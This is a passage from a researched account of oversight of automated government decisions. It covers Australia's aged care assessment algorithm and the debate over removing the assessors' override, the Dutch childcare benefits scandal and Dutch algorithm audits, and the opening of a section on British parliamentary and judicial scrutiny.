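Carney doubted whether anyone could have stopped Robodebt if it had been lawful, and a later Australian programme has partly tested that doubt. On 1 November 2025 the government started Support at Home, which pays for care in older people's own homes. Software decides how much money each applicant gets and how urgent the case is, and the trained assessor who interviews the applicant cannot change either result. Unlike Robodebt's income averaging, this arrangement has a legal basis in rules made under the Aged Care Act 2024. Within a year, overseers had won a concession from the government, but the first new way around the software's results was not due until January 2027 and was to cover only exceptional cases.

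### From an interview to a budget and a place in the queue

The assessors work for organisations that hold five-year government contracts worth $1.5 billion in total, according to *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a page about a possible audit by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO). An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire. The tool includes eleven standard clinical tests for problems such as memory loss or poor mobility, and the assessor uses those relevant to the case.

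Two separate algorithms then process the answers. One assigns the applicant to a funding class or finds that they do not qualify for ongoing help at home. According to talking points in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), released under freedom-of-information law, this calculation has three layers. The first covers what the person can do, the second covers how well existing help meets the person's needs, and the third adds "compounding factors" that make a case more complex than similar ones.

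If two women both need help with showering and cooking, the first layer treats them alike. If one of them lives with a daughter who already helps, the second layer separates them, and if the other also has early dementia, the third may raise her class further. The third layer consists of regression equations whose weights come from a statistical analysis of earlier cases. Brown's *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm* reports that Sam Rae, the minister for aged care, insists none of this is artificial intelligence. The department calls the process rule-based, and it is far simpler than a neural network.

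The other algorithm assigns a priority category, which determines how long the applicant waits for the money. SBS, a public broadcaster, reported the case of 91-year-old John Wilson. The tool gave him a Level 7 package worth $58,000 a year, the second-highest level and more than his family had expected. It also ranked him as low priority, with a wait of ten months. In January 2026 his daughter wrote several letters to the minister arguing that he might not live that long, and he died before the funding came.

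The assessment assigned Wilson a generous level of funding, and only the priority result caused harm. An auditor who checked only funding levels would have counted his case as a success.

### Taking the decision away from the assessor

A Senate inquiry later heard that the government had decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the human override, according to Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. But a workforce guide of May 2025, a year after that budget, still let assessors accept or adjust the tool's results, as the aged care news site HelloCare (2025) pointed out, and the software had buttons for doing so.

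The department planned to send out a revised manual on 31 October 2025, the day before the new programme began, and senior officials prepared to phone the assessment organisations about it. Assessors could still override the tool to recommend residential care or a short-term service, such as end-of-life care, but they had to accept its result for ongoing help at home. The manual did not allow them to move a person even from Level 3 to Level 4.

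The department argued that section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 sets out the criteria for each class so exactly that nobody can approve a different one. An official called an assessment delegate still legally makes the decision under section 78 of the Act, but the delegate must follow the criteria, and the algorithm applies them. In the terms used earlier, the delegate is a human in the chain of delegation who answers for the decision but cannot make a different one.

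Officials also drafted answers to awkward questions, including how anybody would know that the algorithm's result was correct once assessors could no longer use their clinical judgement to change it. In the draft, they cited the 22,000 assessments used to build the algorithm and promised regular monitoring. They also wrote that assessors could not override the result for First Nations people but could choose culturally appropriate tests.

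The override button stayed in the system, and anyone who used it had to type a reason. From 1 November the department monitored these entries as part of managing its contracts, so that it could deal with assessors who strayed from the guidance, at first through what it called a supportive and educational approach. The department could have made better use of the entries by looking for possible faults in the algorithm, since they recorded why experienced assessors thought a result was wrong, but under the new rule assessors had to stop submitting them.

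In a released email dated 19 October 2025, an official considered Recommendation 17.1 of the Robodebt royal commission, which said that independent experts should be able to examine the government's algorithms. The official wrote that this would be possible because the tool "is not a black box model", and noted that the published rules covered only the first two layers and omitted the regression equations. The department therefore knew before the launch that outsiders could not reconstruct the full calculation, and that there was no mathematical obstacle to letting them do so. This was secrecy, the easiest to fix of Busuioc's three kinds of opacity.

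The papers do not show what ministers knew. They include no ministerial briefing, and the department withheld many pages as legal advice or internal deliberation. It took a royal commission to get such documents released about Robodebt.

### What the trials had tested

The department has a reasonable case for a uniform method. If some assessors are more generous than others, people with the same needs get different amounts. If overrides mostly raise funding, the extra money comes from people further down the queue when the budget is fixed. Assessors' time is also scarce, and about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, according to the audit office's page.

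Consistent results are useful only if they are roughly right, and the evidence that they were was thin. The department cited 22,000 live trials in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25. But the website Aged Care Guide reports that the algorithm was never trialled before its rollout, according to evidence given at Senate estimates, the hearings where senators question officials about spending.

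Both statements can be true, because the 2023 trial tested the questionnaire. For three months, assessors used it with older people and collected 22,002 sets of answers, which the department wanted for designing a classification. It then hired Taylor Fry, an actuarial consultancy, to judge whether the data were fit for that purpose. Taylor Fry's review, which the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing has released, did not examine the modelling. It dealt mainly with a system that would run alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25. The reviewers wrote that their scope did not include whether the software would work well enough to replace the human decision-maker.

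They also advised that a classification meant to control funding should first run for a period without affecting anyone's money, and that the department should not rely solely on their opinion. They understood that substantial testing would come before any decision about how far a human kept the final say. If the evidence to the Senate inquiry is right, the government made that decision before the May 2024 budget, and therefore before the 200,000 assessments that the department now cites in the tool's defence.

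The trial data also had gaps. Fewer than 3% of the 22,000 people in the trial, or about 660 at most, took the tests for incontinence or depression, probably because the others showed no sign of needing them. Few people took the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors how important they were. Neither gap is alarming in a pilot, but any weight the final formula gives to these conditions may be based on far fewer than 22,000 cases.

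An outside organisation had looked at the data, but no clinicians had independently assessed a set of older people to see whether the algorithm gave them the right level of support. The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* describes how officials acknowledged this when David Pocock, an independent senator, questioned them.

Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* makes the broader criticism that each of the eleven clinical tests has its own error rate and that these errors compound when the tool combines them, though errors in independent measurements can partly cancel out. Its stronger point is that no studies show how well the combined result predicts the services people go on to need. It also warns that the algorithm may set funding systematically lower than experts would. Comparing the algorithm's results with clinicians'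 judgments before it was used to decide anyone's care would have settled that question.

### Complaints without an error rate

An applicant who disagrees with a funding class has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. More than 1,000 people had asked for a review by the time of Brown's report, and Aged Care Guide gives some of the outcomes. Reviewers ruled on the substance of 224 decisions, affirming 92 and changing or setting aside 132 (59%). Applicants withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing.

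That proportion is high, but it is weak evidence of the tool's overall error rate. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have received a wrong result, and many people with wrong results never ask, because they are ill or exhausted or assume the figure must be correct. It is also unclear what the reviewers corrected. They can correct a wrong answer in the questionnaire, but if the rules are as strict as the department says, it is harder to see how they could correct a result that the tool calculated properly from accurate answers.

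Members of parliament took up the complaints early. Egan (2026), in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*, reports that on 9 February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan, a doctor, asked Rae in the House of Representatives whether the reforms were "just 'robo aged care'". Twenty-one federal politicians from different parties signed an open letter asking for human oversight to return. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's own advisory panel on aged care, also compared the system to Robodebt, whose name had become shorthand among politicians and journalists for this kind of failure.

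The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation in mid-April that at first looked narrow. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that the office would examine the hundreds of complaints it knew of but not the algorithm behind them, a distinction critics found absurd. But the human rights and age discrimination commissioners welcomed the investigation in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), stressing that older people needed human oversight, transparency and a way to seek review.

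### What the Ombudsman found and did not test

The Ombudsman's main finding, published on 26 October 2026, was that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the reasons were that assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and that public information did not adequately explain how their entries led to it. The Ombudsman wrote that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two of the Robodebt commission's recommendations, one on explanation, review and open algorithms, and the other on a body to monitor automated decisions.

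The Ombudsman did much better this time than in its 2017 report on Robodebt, which ministers used to deflect criticism. This also partly answers Carney. A court can set aside an unlawful decision, but it can do little for an applicant whose result follows the rules exactly. The Ombudsman can find lawful conduct unreasonable and recommend that Parliament change the law, as it did here.

The Ombudsman observed that the department's trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. But the Ombudsman's investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people received a wrong result.

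The second omission is serious because the case for urgency depends on how many assessments are wrong. If assessments continue at about 200,000 a year, an error rate of 1% would produce about 2,300 wrong results in the fourteen months between the launch and January 2027, and a rate of 10% would produce about 23,000. The lower rate would suggest a good tool that needs a way to handle exceptions, and the higher rate a tool that the government should withdraw until it is repaired. Nobody outside the department, and perhaps nobody inside it, can say which rate is closer to the truth.

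Estimating the tool's error rate would not be very hard. By the sampling formula given earlier, 385 randomly chosen applicants would be enough to get within five percentage points. Clinicians would have to reassess each person without seeing the tool's answer, ideally in pairs, since experts disagree with one another. That takes far more work than reading files, but 385 is about 0.2% of the assessments that the department's contractors completed in 2024–25. An ombudsman's office would need money to hire geriatricians, since its staff are investigators and lawyers.

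On 6 October, the department published information about the classification algorithm, which is one part of the calculation. This was almost a year after the official's email about independent experts and twenty days before the Ombudsman's report, which suggests, but does not prove, that the investigation helped. The Ombudsman welcomed the release but could not yet tell whether outside experts would be able to reproduce an applicant's result from it. Because the release concerned classification, John Wilson's family could not have learned from it why he should wait ten months at the age of 91.

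### An override bill and a narrower amendment

The government's first adjustment, in June, changed how assessors can correct errors in an assessment. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) argues that this was too little, noting that even some of the tool's designers had described its results as wrong. Correcting errors helps applicants whose assessor entered something incorrectly, but not those who get a wrong result from correct entries.

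By August the Senate was considering a stronger remedy, the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026, introduced by Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on health and aged care. The governing Labor Party has no majority in the Senate but a large one in the House of Representatives. Senators can therefore hold an inquiry, question officials and pass a bill that the government dislikes, but it cannot become law unless the House also passes it.

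The government accepted that humans should sometimes be able to overrule the tool, and in September it offered its own amendment, which was narrower than Ruston's bill. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. The Ombudsman recommended a broader power that would let assessment delegates substitute their own decision whenever a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to its escalation process for complex cases.

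The difference in wording could decide most cases. Suppose the tool puts a widower in Level 4, but the assessor has seen him struggle on his stairs and thinks he needs Level 5. Under the Ombudsman's test, the delegate could raise his level if Level 4 was clinically inappropriate. Under a test of exceptional circumstances, he might well stay in Level 4 because nothing about him is exceptional. Everyone else whose result was wrong in an ordinary way might also be left at the wrong level.

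In November a Senate committee's interim report called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026). The committee blamed flawed scoring for severe delays that raised costs and pushed people into hospital or residential care too early. If that is right, strict limits on home care increase spending elsewhere, which offsets some of the savings. Yesil, a doctor who works on medical AI, adds that an override would leave the faulty scoring in place. It would also depend on assessors noticing the faults and being willing to contradict the algorithm.

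That is a good reason to do more than restore the override, but it doesn't justify withholding it. The government has announced an independent review of the classification and priority mechanisms, with a report due in Parliament in the first half of 2027. If the reviewers compare the tool's results with clinicians' judgements, they will produce the figure that has been missing so far. The national audit office could do something similar, but an audit is still only a possibility.

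Overseers won changes to a lawful scheme without a change of government, and faster than they stopped Robodebt. Within a year of the launch, the government accepted the principle that humans should be able to override the algorithm. But the concession is partial, and it came after a public campaign in which families had to describe their parents' last months to journalists.

### Disability insurance and the missing general law

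The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for Australians with disabilities, is heading in a similar direction to aged care. *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, by Laura Davy of the Australian National University, describes a move towards computer-guided tools that generate a person's budget after an assessment of needs. Many people fear "robo-planning". Davy sees the same temptation in Robodebt, the NDIS and aged care. Governments have to balance consistency and cost against care for people in complicated situations, and they hand part of that balancing to a computer.

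The government's 2026 legislation on the NDIS raises a harder problem than the aged care rules do, because it allows the automation of discretionary judgements, in which the law leaves an official room to weigh a person's circumstances. Automating such a judgement requires someone to decide in advance how much each circumstance counts, and that choice may not appear in the statute that Parliament debated. In aged care, the rules removed the discretion first and the software then applied fixed criteria, so critics can read most of the criteria and argue that they are wrong.

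A Senate committee examined the legislation, received thousands of submissions and had published an interim report by the start of July 2026. The World Socialist Web Site's *Australia* (2026) called that report a whitewash and predicted that Labor would force the legislation through despite widespread opposition. The source is partisan and fiercely hostile to the government, but the number of submissions suggests that people with disabilities and their families understood what was at stake. Unlike the aged care applicants, they could object before the change affected anyone's budget.

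Kate Chaney, an independent MP, has proposed safeguards that would not require a new campaign for each programme. Her private member's bill, the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026, which Wright reported on in September, would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review across aged care, the NDIS and other federal services. An assessor's power to depart from a result would then no longer depend on the wording of section 81-10.

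A general law would also resolve an oddity in the Ombudsman's report, which criticised the health department for not complying with the recommendation on a body to monitor automated decisions. A department can publish its own algorithm, but only the government and Parliament can create an independent body to inspect the department. Chaney's bill cannot pass the House without Labor's votes, and the government prefers its own framework for automated decisions. It promised that framework in November 2023, but the framework was still a plan in 2026, when the aged care tool had been deciding cases for months.

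## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021 over a scandal in childcare benefits. The tax authority had falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded that they repay whole years of benefits, often because of small errors. Software selected many of the claims that officials checked, but the debts were so large because of a harsh reading of a law parliament had passed, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. Eleven days after the cabinet resigned, the national audit office published a study of government algorithms. By 2026, when Australia was still planning its rules for automated decisions, the Dutch office had been examining government algorithms for more than five years.

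### How the software chose claims

Since 2005, Dutch parents on lower and middle incomes have been able to claim a benefit that covers part of the cost of a registered nursery or childminder. The tax authority pays it in advance, based on the parents' estimate of the coming year's costs, and checks the details later. At first almost everyone who applied received the money.

The authority could not check every claim closely, so it ranked them by risk. Constitutional lawyers at the Council of Europe wrote the Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) at the Dutch parliament's request. The opinion describes a risk-classification model that learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model scored each application for its risk of being wrong, and officials examined the suspect ones. Citizenship was one of the model's many indicators.

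Dutch News' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports Amnesty International's finding that the model contained the category "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" and gave higher risk scores to people who answered no. Removing that category might not have been enough, because an apparently neutral feature such as a postcode can act as a proxy for nationality or ethnicity, as Amnesty's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains. According to Amnesty, the official who reviewed a high-scoring claim did not learn why the model had flagged it, and so could not tell when citizenship had been the deciding factor.

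According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws revealed in 2020 that the tax authority had also kept secret blacklists of possible fraudsters for two decades. The lists mixed credible tips with unsubstantiated ones, and people could neither find out why they were listed nor defend themselves. Being listed raised a parent's risk score for childcare benefit.

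The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all childcare benefit applications from 2014 and 2018. It found that the authority was up to twice as likely to select parents of foreign descent for some form of scrutiny, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). That figure reflects both human choices and the model's scores.

### A missing €300 and a debt of €12,000

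Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves and prove it with bank statements. The benefits law said that after a correction, "the person concerned shall owe the entire amount of the recovery". The tax authority read this as an all-or-nothing rule, so a parent who could not prove she had paid her full share lost her right to the benefit for the entire year.

Suppose a mother's childcare costs €15,000 a year. The state pays €12,000 and she must pay €3,000, but her bank statements show only €2,700. She can therefore account for €14,700, or 98% of the cost. A proportionate rule would give her 98% of the benefit and ask her to return the other 2%:

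€12,000 × (1 − 14,700/15,000) = €240.

Under the all-or-nothing rule, she owed €12,000 instead of €240. The authority could go back five years, so a parent who made the same mistake every year could owe €60,000 instead of €1,200. In some real cases, the benefit was about €30,000 a year, and the authority demanded all of it back for several years.

The law obliged people to repay whatever amount was recoverable, but its wording did not say that a gap of €300 made the whole year's benefit recoverable.

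Officials made matters worse by labelling parents as guilty of "intent or gross negligence", which barred them from repaying in instalments. Some 25,000 to 35,000 people received this label between 2012 and 2019. A later review found that 94% of the labels were unjustified, because the authority had no clear evidence, had not properly recorded its reason or had not told the parents what it was.

### How much was the model's fault?

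The model influenced which parents were checked, but not how much they had to repay. If the authority had picked claims by lottery, parents of foreign descent would have faced fewer checks, but the mother in the example would still have owed €12,000 if her claim had been drawn. If the authority had kept the biased model and demanded only €240 from her, the selection would still have been discriminatory, but far fewer families would have fallen deeply into debt.

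Some of the worst treatment began without a risk score. In 2013 the Ministry of Finance set up an anti-fraud team that acted on staff tips about people who might be helping others commit fraud. In a case known as CAF 11, the team investigated a childminding agency, and the authority unlawfully stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents who used the agency. The team assumed that 80% of the recipients were "bad" and 20% "good", but it eventually found no fraud.

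Amnesty is right that the model introduced ethnic profiling into a routine process, which was a serious wrong regardless of the recovery rules. But the all-or-nothing rule and the officials who treated a mistake as evidence of guilt contributed more to the financial ruin than the model did. As in Robodebt, people had made the most damaging decisions before any software ran.

### A parliament that chose a machine

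In 2004 the Council of State, which advises the government on bills and also contains the highest administrative court, recommended a hardship clause that would have let officials depart from the rules in distressing or unforeseen cases. According to *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), the report of a later inquiry by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the cabinet refused because it thought the benefits office had so many payments to make that it would have to work mechanically, and exceptions would disrupt this. The body representing the judiciary worried that such a clause would bring frequent appeals.

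Members of parliament considered adding a general clause but dropped the idea and passed only a narrow version, which dealt with the effects of the test on people's assets. One of the two members who proposed it, Pieter Omtzigt, later did as much as anyone in parliament to expose the scandal.

Politicians became much keener on strict enforcement in 2013, when the public learned that a criminal gang had brought people to the Netherlands, registered them as residents and claimed housing and healthcare benefits in their names. The pressure to stop fraud extended to childcare claims too. The inquiry later described an overheated political demand for action, in which people quickly came to see every mistake as fraud.

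In August of that year, officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs warned that recovering everything was a heavy punishment for parents who had not known they were doing anything wrong. That ministry set the rules for childcare benefit and the Ministry of Finance carried them out, so each could treat the problem as partly the other's. This is a clear case of Bovens's problem of many hands.

Oversight that relies on complaints works badly when the people receiving them asked for the policy that causes them. A parent who wrote to parliament about a ruinous repayment demand was complaining to the people who had approved the law, many of whom had wanted it enforced that way.

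### Memos that did not reach parliament

Even members who wanted to investigate often could not get the facts. The inquiry found that ministers had repeatedly given the lower house late, incomplete and incorrect information. Officials sometimes withheld material from parliamentary answers, document releases and court files to get the legal or political result they wanted. They often relied on an exemption for civil servants' "personal policy opinions", which the inquiry thought they had applied too broadly.

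The best-known example is a 2017 memo in which Sandra Palmen, then the tax authority's chief legal adviser on benefits, described serious problems in the childcare benefit system. Officials did not put it in the proper file and left it out of briefings for the responsible junior minister in 2019. Parliament received a version with the most important passages blacked out in October 2020, and the full text only that December. The officials Weber described kept parliament ignorant in much the same way, but here the junior minister was poorly informed as well.

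The National Ombudsman did better than his Australian counterpart. In his August 2017 report on CAF 11, he concluded that the authority had been disproportionately harsh to 232 families and recommended compensation. But officials regarded the affair as an isolated case they had already solved, and the authority left the parents to apply for damages themselves rather than offering them money. The Ombudsman could not compel it to do more, and the courts did not change course for another two years.

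### The court that upheld the rule

Some parents won their cases in the lower courts. The tax authority appealed to the Council of State's judicial division, which confirmed the all-or-nothing rule. Unlike the Australian welfare department, the Dutch authority could appeal with confidence, and each appeal it won made the next parent's case harder to win.

The judges may also have lacked relevant information. The Venice Commission notes that the authority apparently withheld its general instructions from the files it sent to the courts. But even without those instructions, the court could have seen that a debt of many thousands of euros was out of proportion to a small gap in someone's receipts.

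In two judgments on 23 October 2019, the court changed its position and applied the principle of proportionality, which requires a measure to be no harsher than its purpose justifies. Parliament had not amended the law in the meantime, so the court could have read it this way earlier. The inquiry similarly found that the administrative courts had for years helped to keep enforcement harsher than the statute required.

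Individual appeals therefore gave no protection against a mistaken rule, because for most of a decade the court was unwilling to question the agency's reading of the law.

### How outsiders forced the case open

Lawyers persisted after most of the official routes had failed. Eva González Pérez, who represented many of the CAF 11 parents, pressed the authority for documents and found journalists and politicians willing to listen. Jan Kleinnijenhuis of *Trouw* and Pieter Klein of RTL Nieuws published what they uncovered. In parliament, Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, of the opposition Socialist Party, repeatedly asked questions. Omtzigt was investigating a cabinet that included his own party.

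In November 2019 an official advisory committee found that the tax authority had acted with institutional bias in CAF 11. Reports the following March showed that the problems went well beyond that case. Parliament then set up an inquiry, which heard ministers and senior officials under oath over eleven days in November 2020 and reported on 17 December. It concluded that parents had never stood a chance, and it blamed the legislature and the courts as well as the tax authority.

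The inquiry shows both the value and the limits of Weber's remedy. Public questioning under oath quickly established how much ministers and officials had known. But parliament had excluded its own role from the inquiry, along with the blacklists and the risk profiles that used nationality, so the investigation that led to the cabinet's resignation never examined the algorithm.

Prime Minister Mark Rutte and his cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. Rutte's party won the election, and he led the next government.

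The Venice Commission (2021) said in a press release that the failings were systemic and involved all branches of government, but that the mechanisms of the rule of law had eventually worked. That is fair, but a parent who received a demand in 2012 had to wait at least seven years for them to work.

### A repair operation with its own backlog

By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for redress and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026). Each recognised parent is entitled to at least €30,000, and the average award is about €40,400. Palmen, whose memo had taken so long to reach parliament, signed the report as the junior minister in charge of the recovery operation.

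The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the government's answers to members' questions, puts the cost of the whole operation at about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025. Only a little over €1.7 billion of that was basic compensation to parents. The operation also clears debts, supports families through their municipalities and pays for further losses. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reported that by October 2026 the budget was heading towards €12 billion. State Secretary Palmen hoped to finish the operation by the end of 2027.

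| Recovery operation | At the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Applicants | 69,577 |
| Recognised victims | 43,753 |
| Average award | about €40,400 |
| Total cost so far | about €6.9 billion |
| Objections still open | 8,703 |

The recovery office has struggled with the volume of cases. Judges ordered it 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines. It also told 14,805 parents after a first check that it could not yet recognise them as victims, but recognised them after a fuller review.

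The ministry may also have compensated many parents who were not victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, citing seven sources close to the assessments, that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about these errors, and that the errors had delayed help for genuine victims. At €30,000 or more each, the mistaken payments would total at least €600 million. The ministry is not trying to recover the money.

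If NRC's sources are right, almost half of the recognised victims do not belong in the official total, which therefore counts government decisions rather than actual victims. A generous minimum payment was still defensible in 2021, because the state had just spent years demanding perfect paperwork from these parents. But the office made tens of thousands of payments without acting on evidence about its error rate, which is hard to excuse when it was created to repair the same kind of failure.

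The legal consequences are still growing. In late November 2026 the District Court of The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. On 3 December, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) put parliamentary questions about the ruling to Palmen in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

### Fines, and a court that stopped a system

The Dutch data protection authority did examine how the tax authority used nationality. It reported in July 2020 that the risk system had broken European data protection law and relied on discriminatory data about citizenship. It fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for its handling of claimants' nationality, and another €3.7 million in April 2022 for the blacklist.

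The two fines total less than a thousandth of the recovery operation's cost by the end of 2025. They moved public money from one part of the state to another, so their deterrent effect probably came mostly from the published findings. In July 2024 the regulator warned that government agencies were still widely using ill-considered, discriminatory algorithms (Dutch News, *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*, 2024).

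A separate system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), combined personal data from several public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. A coalition of civil rights groups and a trade union federation sued the state over it. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague stopped the system, finding that the legislation behind it infringed the right to privacy. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* cites the ruling among the reasons for public concern about government algorithms.

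The state had not disclosed the risk model, so the judges could not check how it worked. They ruled against the legislation anyway, because a law allowing such an intrusion must make the system transparent and verifiable enough for people to check it, and this one did not. The claimants had also challenged the legislation as a whole, without waiting for thousands of people to lose individual appeals. That makes the case a better precedent for cases about opaque software than anything the Council of State had decided about childcare benefit. However, the ruling applied only to SyRI's legal basis, not to the tax authority's own model.

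### Auditors who did not wait for complaints

The Netherlands Court of Audit is the national audit office, not a court. Because it chooses its own subjects, its work on algorithms is the closest thing the Netherlands has to routine inspection. It cannot order an agency to stop using an algorithm, but it reports to ministers and parliament.

In *Understanding algorithms* (2021), the Netherlands Court of Audit found that ministers needed to scrutinise the more complex systems better, and produced a framework for auditing them. The framework covers who is responsible for an algorithm, the quality of its data and model, privacy, and the security of the computers it runs on, and it includes ethical questions throughout. The government had no such list of basic requirements of its own.

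In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit applied its audit framework to nine algorithms at nine organisations, which it chose using a risk analysis. Some were simple aids, such as one that finds the right address for a traffic fine. Others partly automated a decision, such as the award of housing benefit.

Six of the nine algorithms failed to meet the basic requirements. The police, for instance, had not checked for bias in a system that predicts where crime is likely to occur. Some organisations had an outside supplier develop and manage an algorithm without agreeing who was responsible for what.

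The auditors deliberately looked for risk and examined only nine algorithms, so the result does not mean that two-thirds of Dutch government algorithms are unsafe. The audit tested whether each organisation had its system under control, not how many people had received a wrong decision. An agency can pass such a test and still apply an unjust rule correctly, so the audit might well have missed the all-or-nothing rule. But an auditor checking for bias should find something like the use of citizenship in the risk model, even if no parent has suspected it.

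The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) also describes what happened when the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for personal care budgets. The bank's staff had more work to do by hand and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

### Counting 433 systems

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit carried out a broader but less detailed review, asking 70 government organisations to list the AI systems they were using or had used. All of them replied, and they listed 433 systems, of which 120 were in regular use and 167 were still experiments. *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) reports that the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half the systems.

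The police had the most AI systems, with 23. The employee insurance agency, UWV, had ten, including one that predicts who will have no income when their benefit ends, so that staff can offer help (NL Times, 2024). The auditors could not rule out that some organisations were using systems that European law would ban from February 2025.

These figures depend on what each organisation chose to report. The auditors cautioned that organisations have an incentive to describe their systems as low-risk, because riskier systems bring more obligations. Van Noordt (2024), in slides presenting the audit, quotes one organisation that had provisionally classed its simpler AI as "minimal" risk and expected to reclassify some systems after a proper assessment. A follow-up that examined a random sample of the "minimal" systems would show how reliable that label is.

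Within about three weeks of the audit, parliament's digital affairs committee, which Palmen then chaired, had sent the government written questions about it and received answers, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024). In reply to another member, the government pointed to its human rights *impact assessment*, a written examination, made before a system is used, of whom it may harm and how to prevent that harm. This was a weak answer, because agencies already had this instrument when they skipped a risk assessment for half their systems.

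Further inspections have come more slowly. In April 2026, the English version of the Netherlands Court of Audit's *ICT and open data* page listed no AI audit later than October 2024. In May 2026, a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to an NL Times headline. The practice was at the centre of the affair and was still in use more than five years after the cabinet fell.

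### A register that lists one system in twenty

After the scandal the government set up a national *algorithm register*, a public list of the automated systems that authorities use, with each system's purpose and safeguards. In principle it should let a journalist or member of parliament discover a risk model before anyone complains about it. In the 2024 audit, only 5% of the 433 systems, or about 22, were in the register. The Court of Audit's English list has no newer measurement, so this remains the best available figure for how complete the register is.

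Judging the register against all 433 systems is a little unfair, because authorities do not have to enter every one. DataGuidance's *Netherlands* explains that they must register those considered high-risk, and many of the 433 were experiments. But even if every registered system was among the 120 in regular use, the register would have covered less than a fifth of those 120. Exempting other systems also gives organisations another reason to call a system low-risk.

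Overseers seem to have made little use of the register so far. The Court of Audit found out which systems the government was running by asking 70 organisations directly, and parliament's committee then asked about the Court's findings. If the auditors had relied on the register, they would have missed about 411 systems. The register and the British transparency records may become more useful as they fill up, but an overseer cannot yet treat a missing entry as evidence that no system exists.

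The gap is probably most serious in local government, which uses the most AI systems. The data protection authority concluded in 2024 that democratic control was insufficient there in particular, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority announces inquiry into AI system risks*. Rotterdam had used an algorithm to score residents' risk of welfare fraud, and the city's audit office warned that the algorithm might be relying on their gender and where they lived. According to the trade magazine Compact, Leijten then asked the government about such algorithms in municipalities across the country. The interior minister, Hanke Bruins Slot, declined to order a national investigation, partly because she thought municipalities were responsible for investigating themselves.

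## Automated government before the British Parliament and courts

A British government department can start using a decision system without asking Parliament. If the system treats people unlawfully, somebody has to notice, find a lawyer and take the department to court. *The Inscrutable Code?* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) traces government software from design to daily use and finds little outside scrutiny at any stage. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards think the most serious result is public ignorance, because people cannot object to unlawful treatment they don't know about.

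### From the contract to the caseworker

Outsiders could first examine a system when a department designs or buys it. At this stage programmers turn law and policy into code, and their team may include nobody who knows the relevant law. A committee of MPs could ask to see the specification, but only if it knew about the purchase. In March 2020 the National Health Service (NHS) hired Palantir, an American data company, to help build a store of Covid-19 data. The contract was worth £1, so anyone monitoring public spending by looking for large sums would have missed it. The NHS awarded it through a fast-track route that did not require a published tender, and no other company could bid. The contract came to light only after privacy activists asked questions, and extending it after the trial cost £23.5 million.

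The next opportunity for oversight comes after a system is bought and before it is first used. Ministers need Parliament's approval to change benefits law, but usually not to have software apply the existing law in a new way. Select committees, the cross-party groups that investigate government departments, can examine a system once it is running but cannot order anyone to change it. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards add that Parliament has a crowded timetable and that a government with a majority can usually get its way.

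Parliament could not feasibly vote on every program, and it has never approved the manuals that human caseworkers follow. But a manual is written in English, so an MP or a claimant's lawyer who obtains one can see what policy it contains. Most readers cannot see the same choices in code, which may also belong to a supplier.

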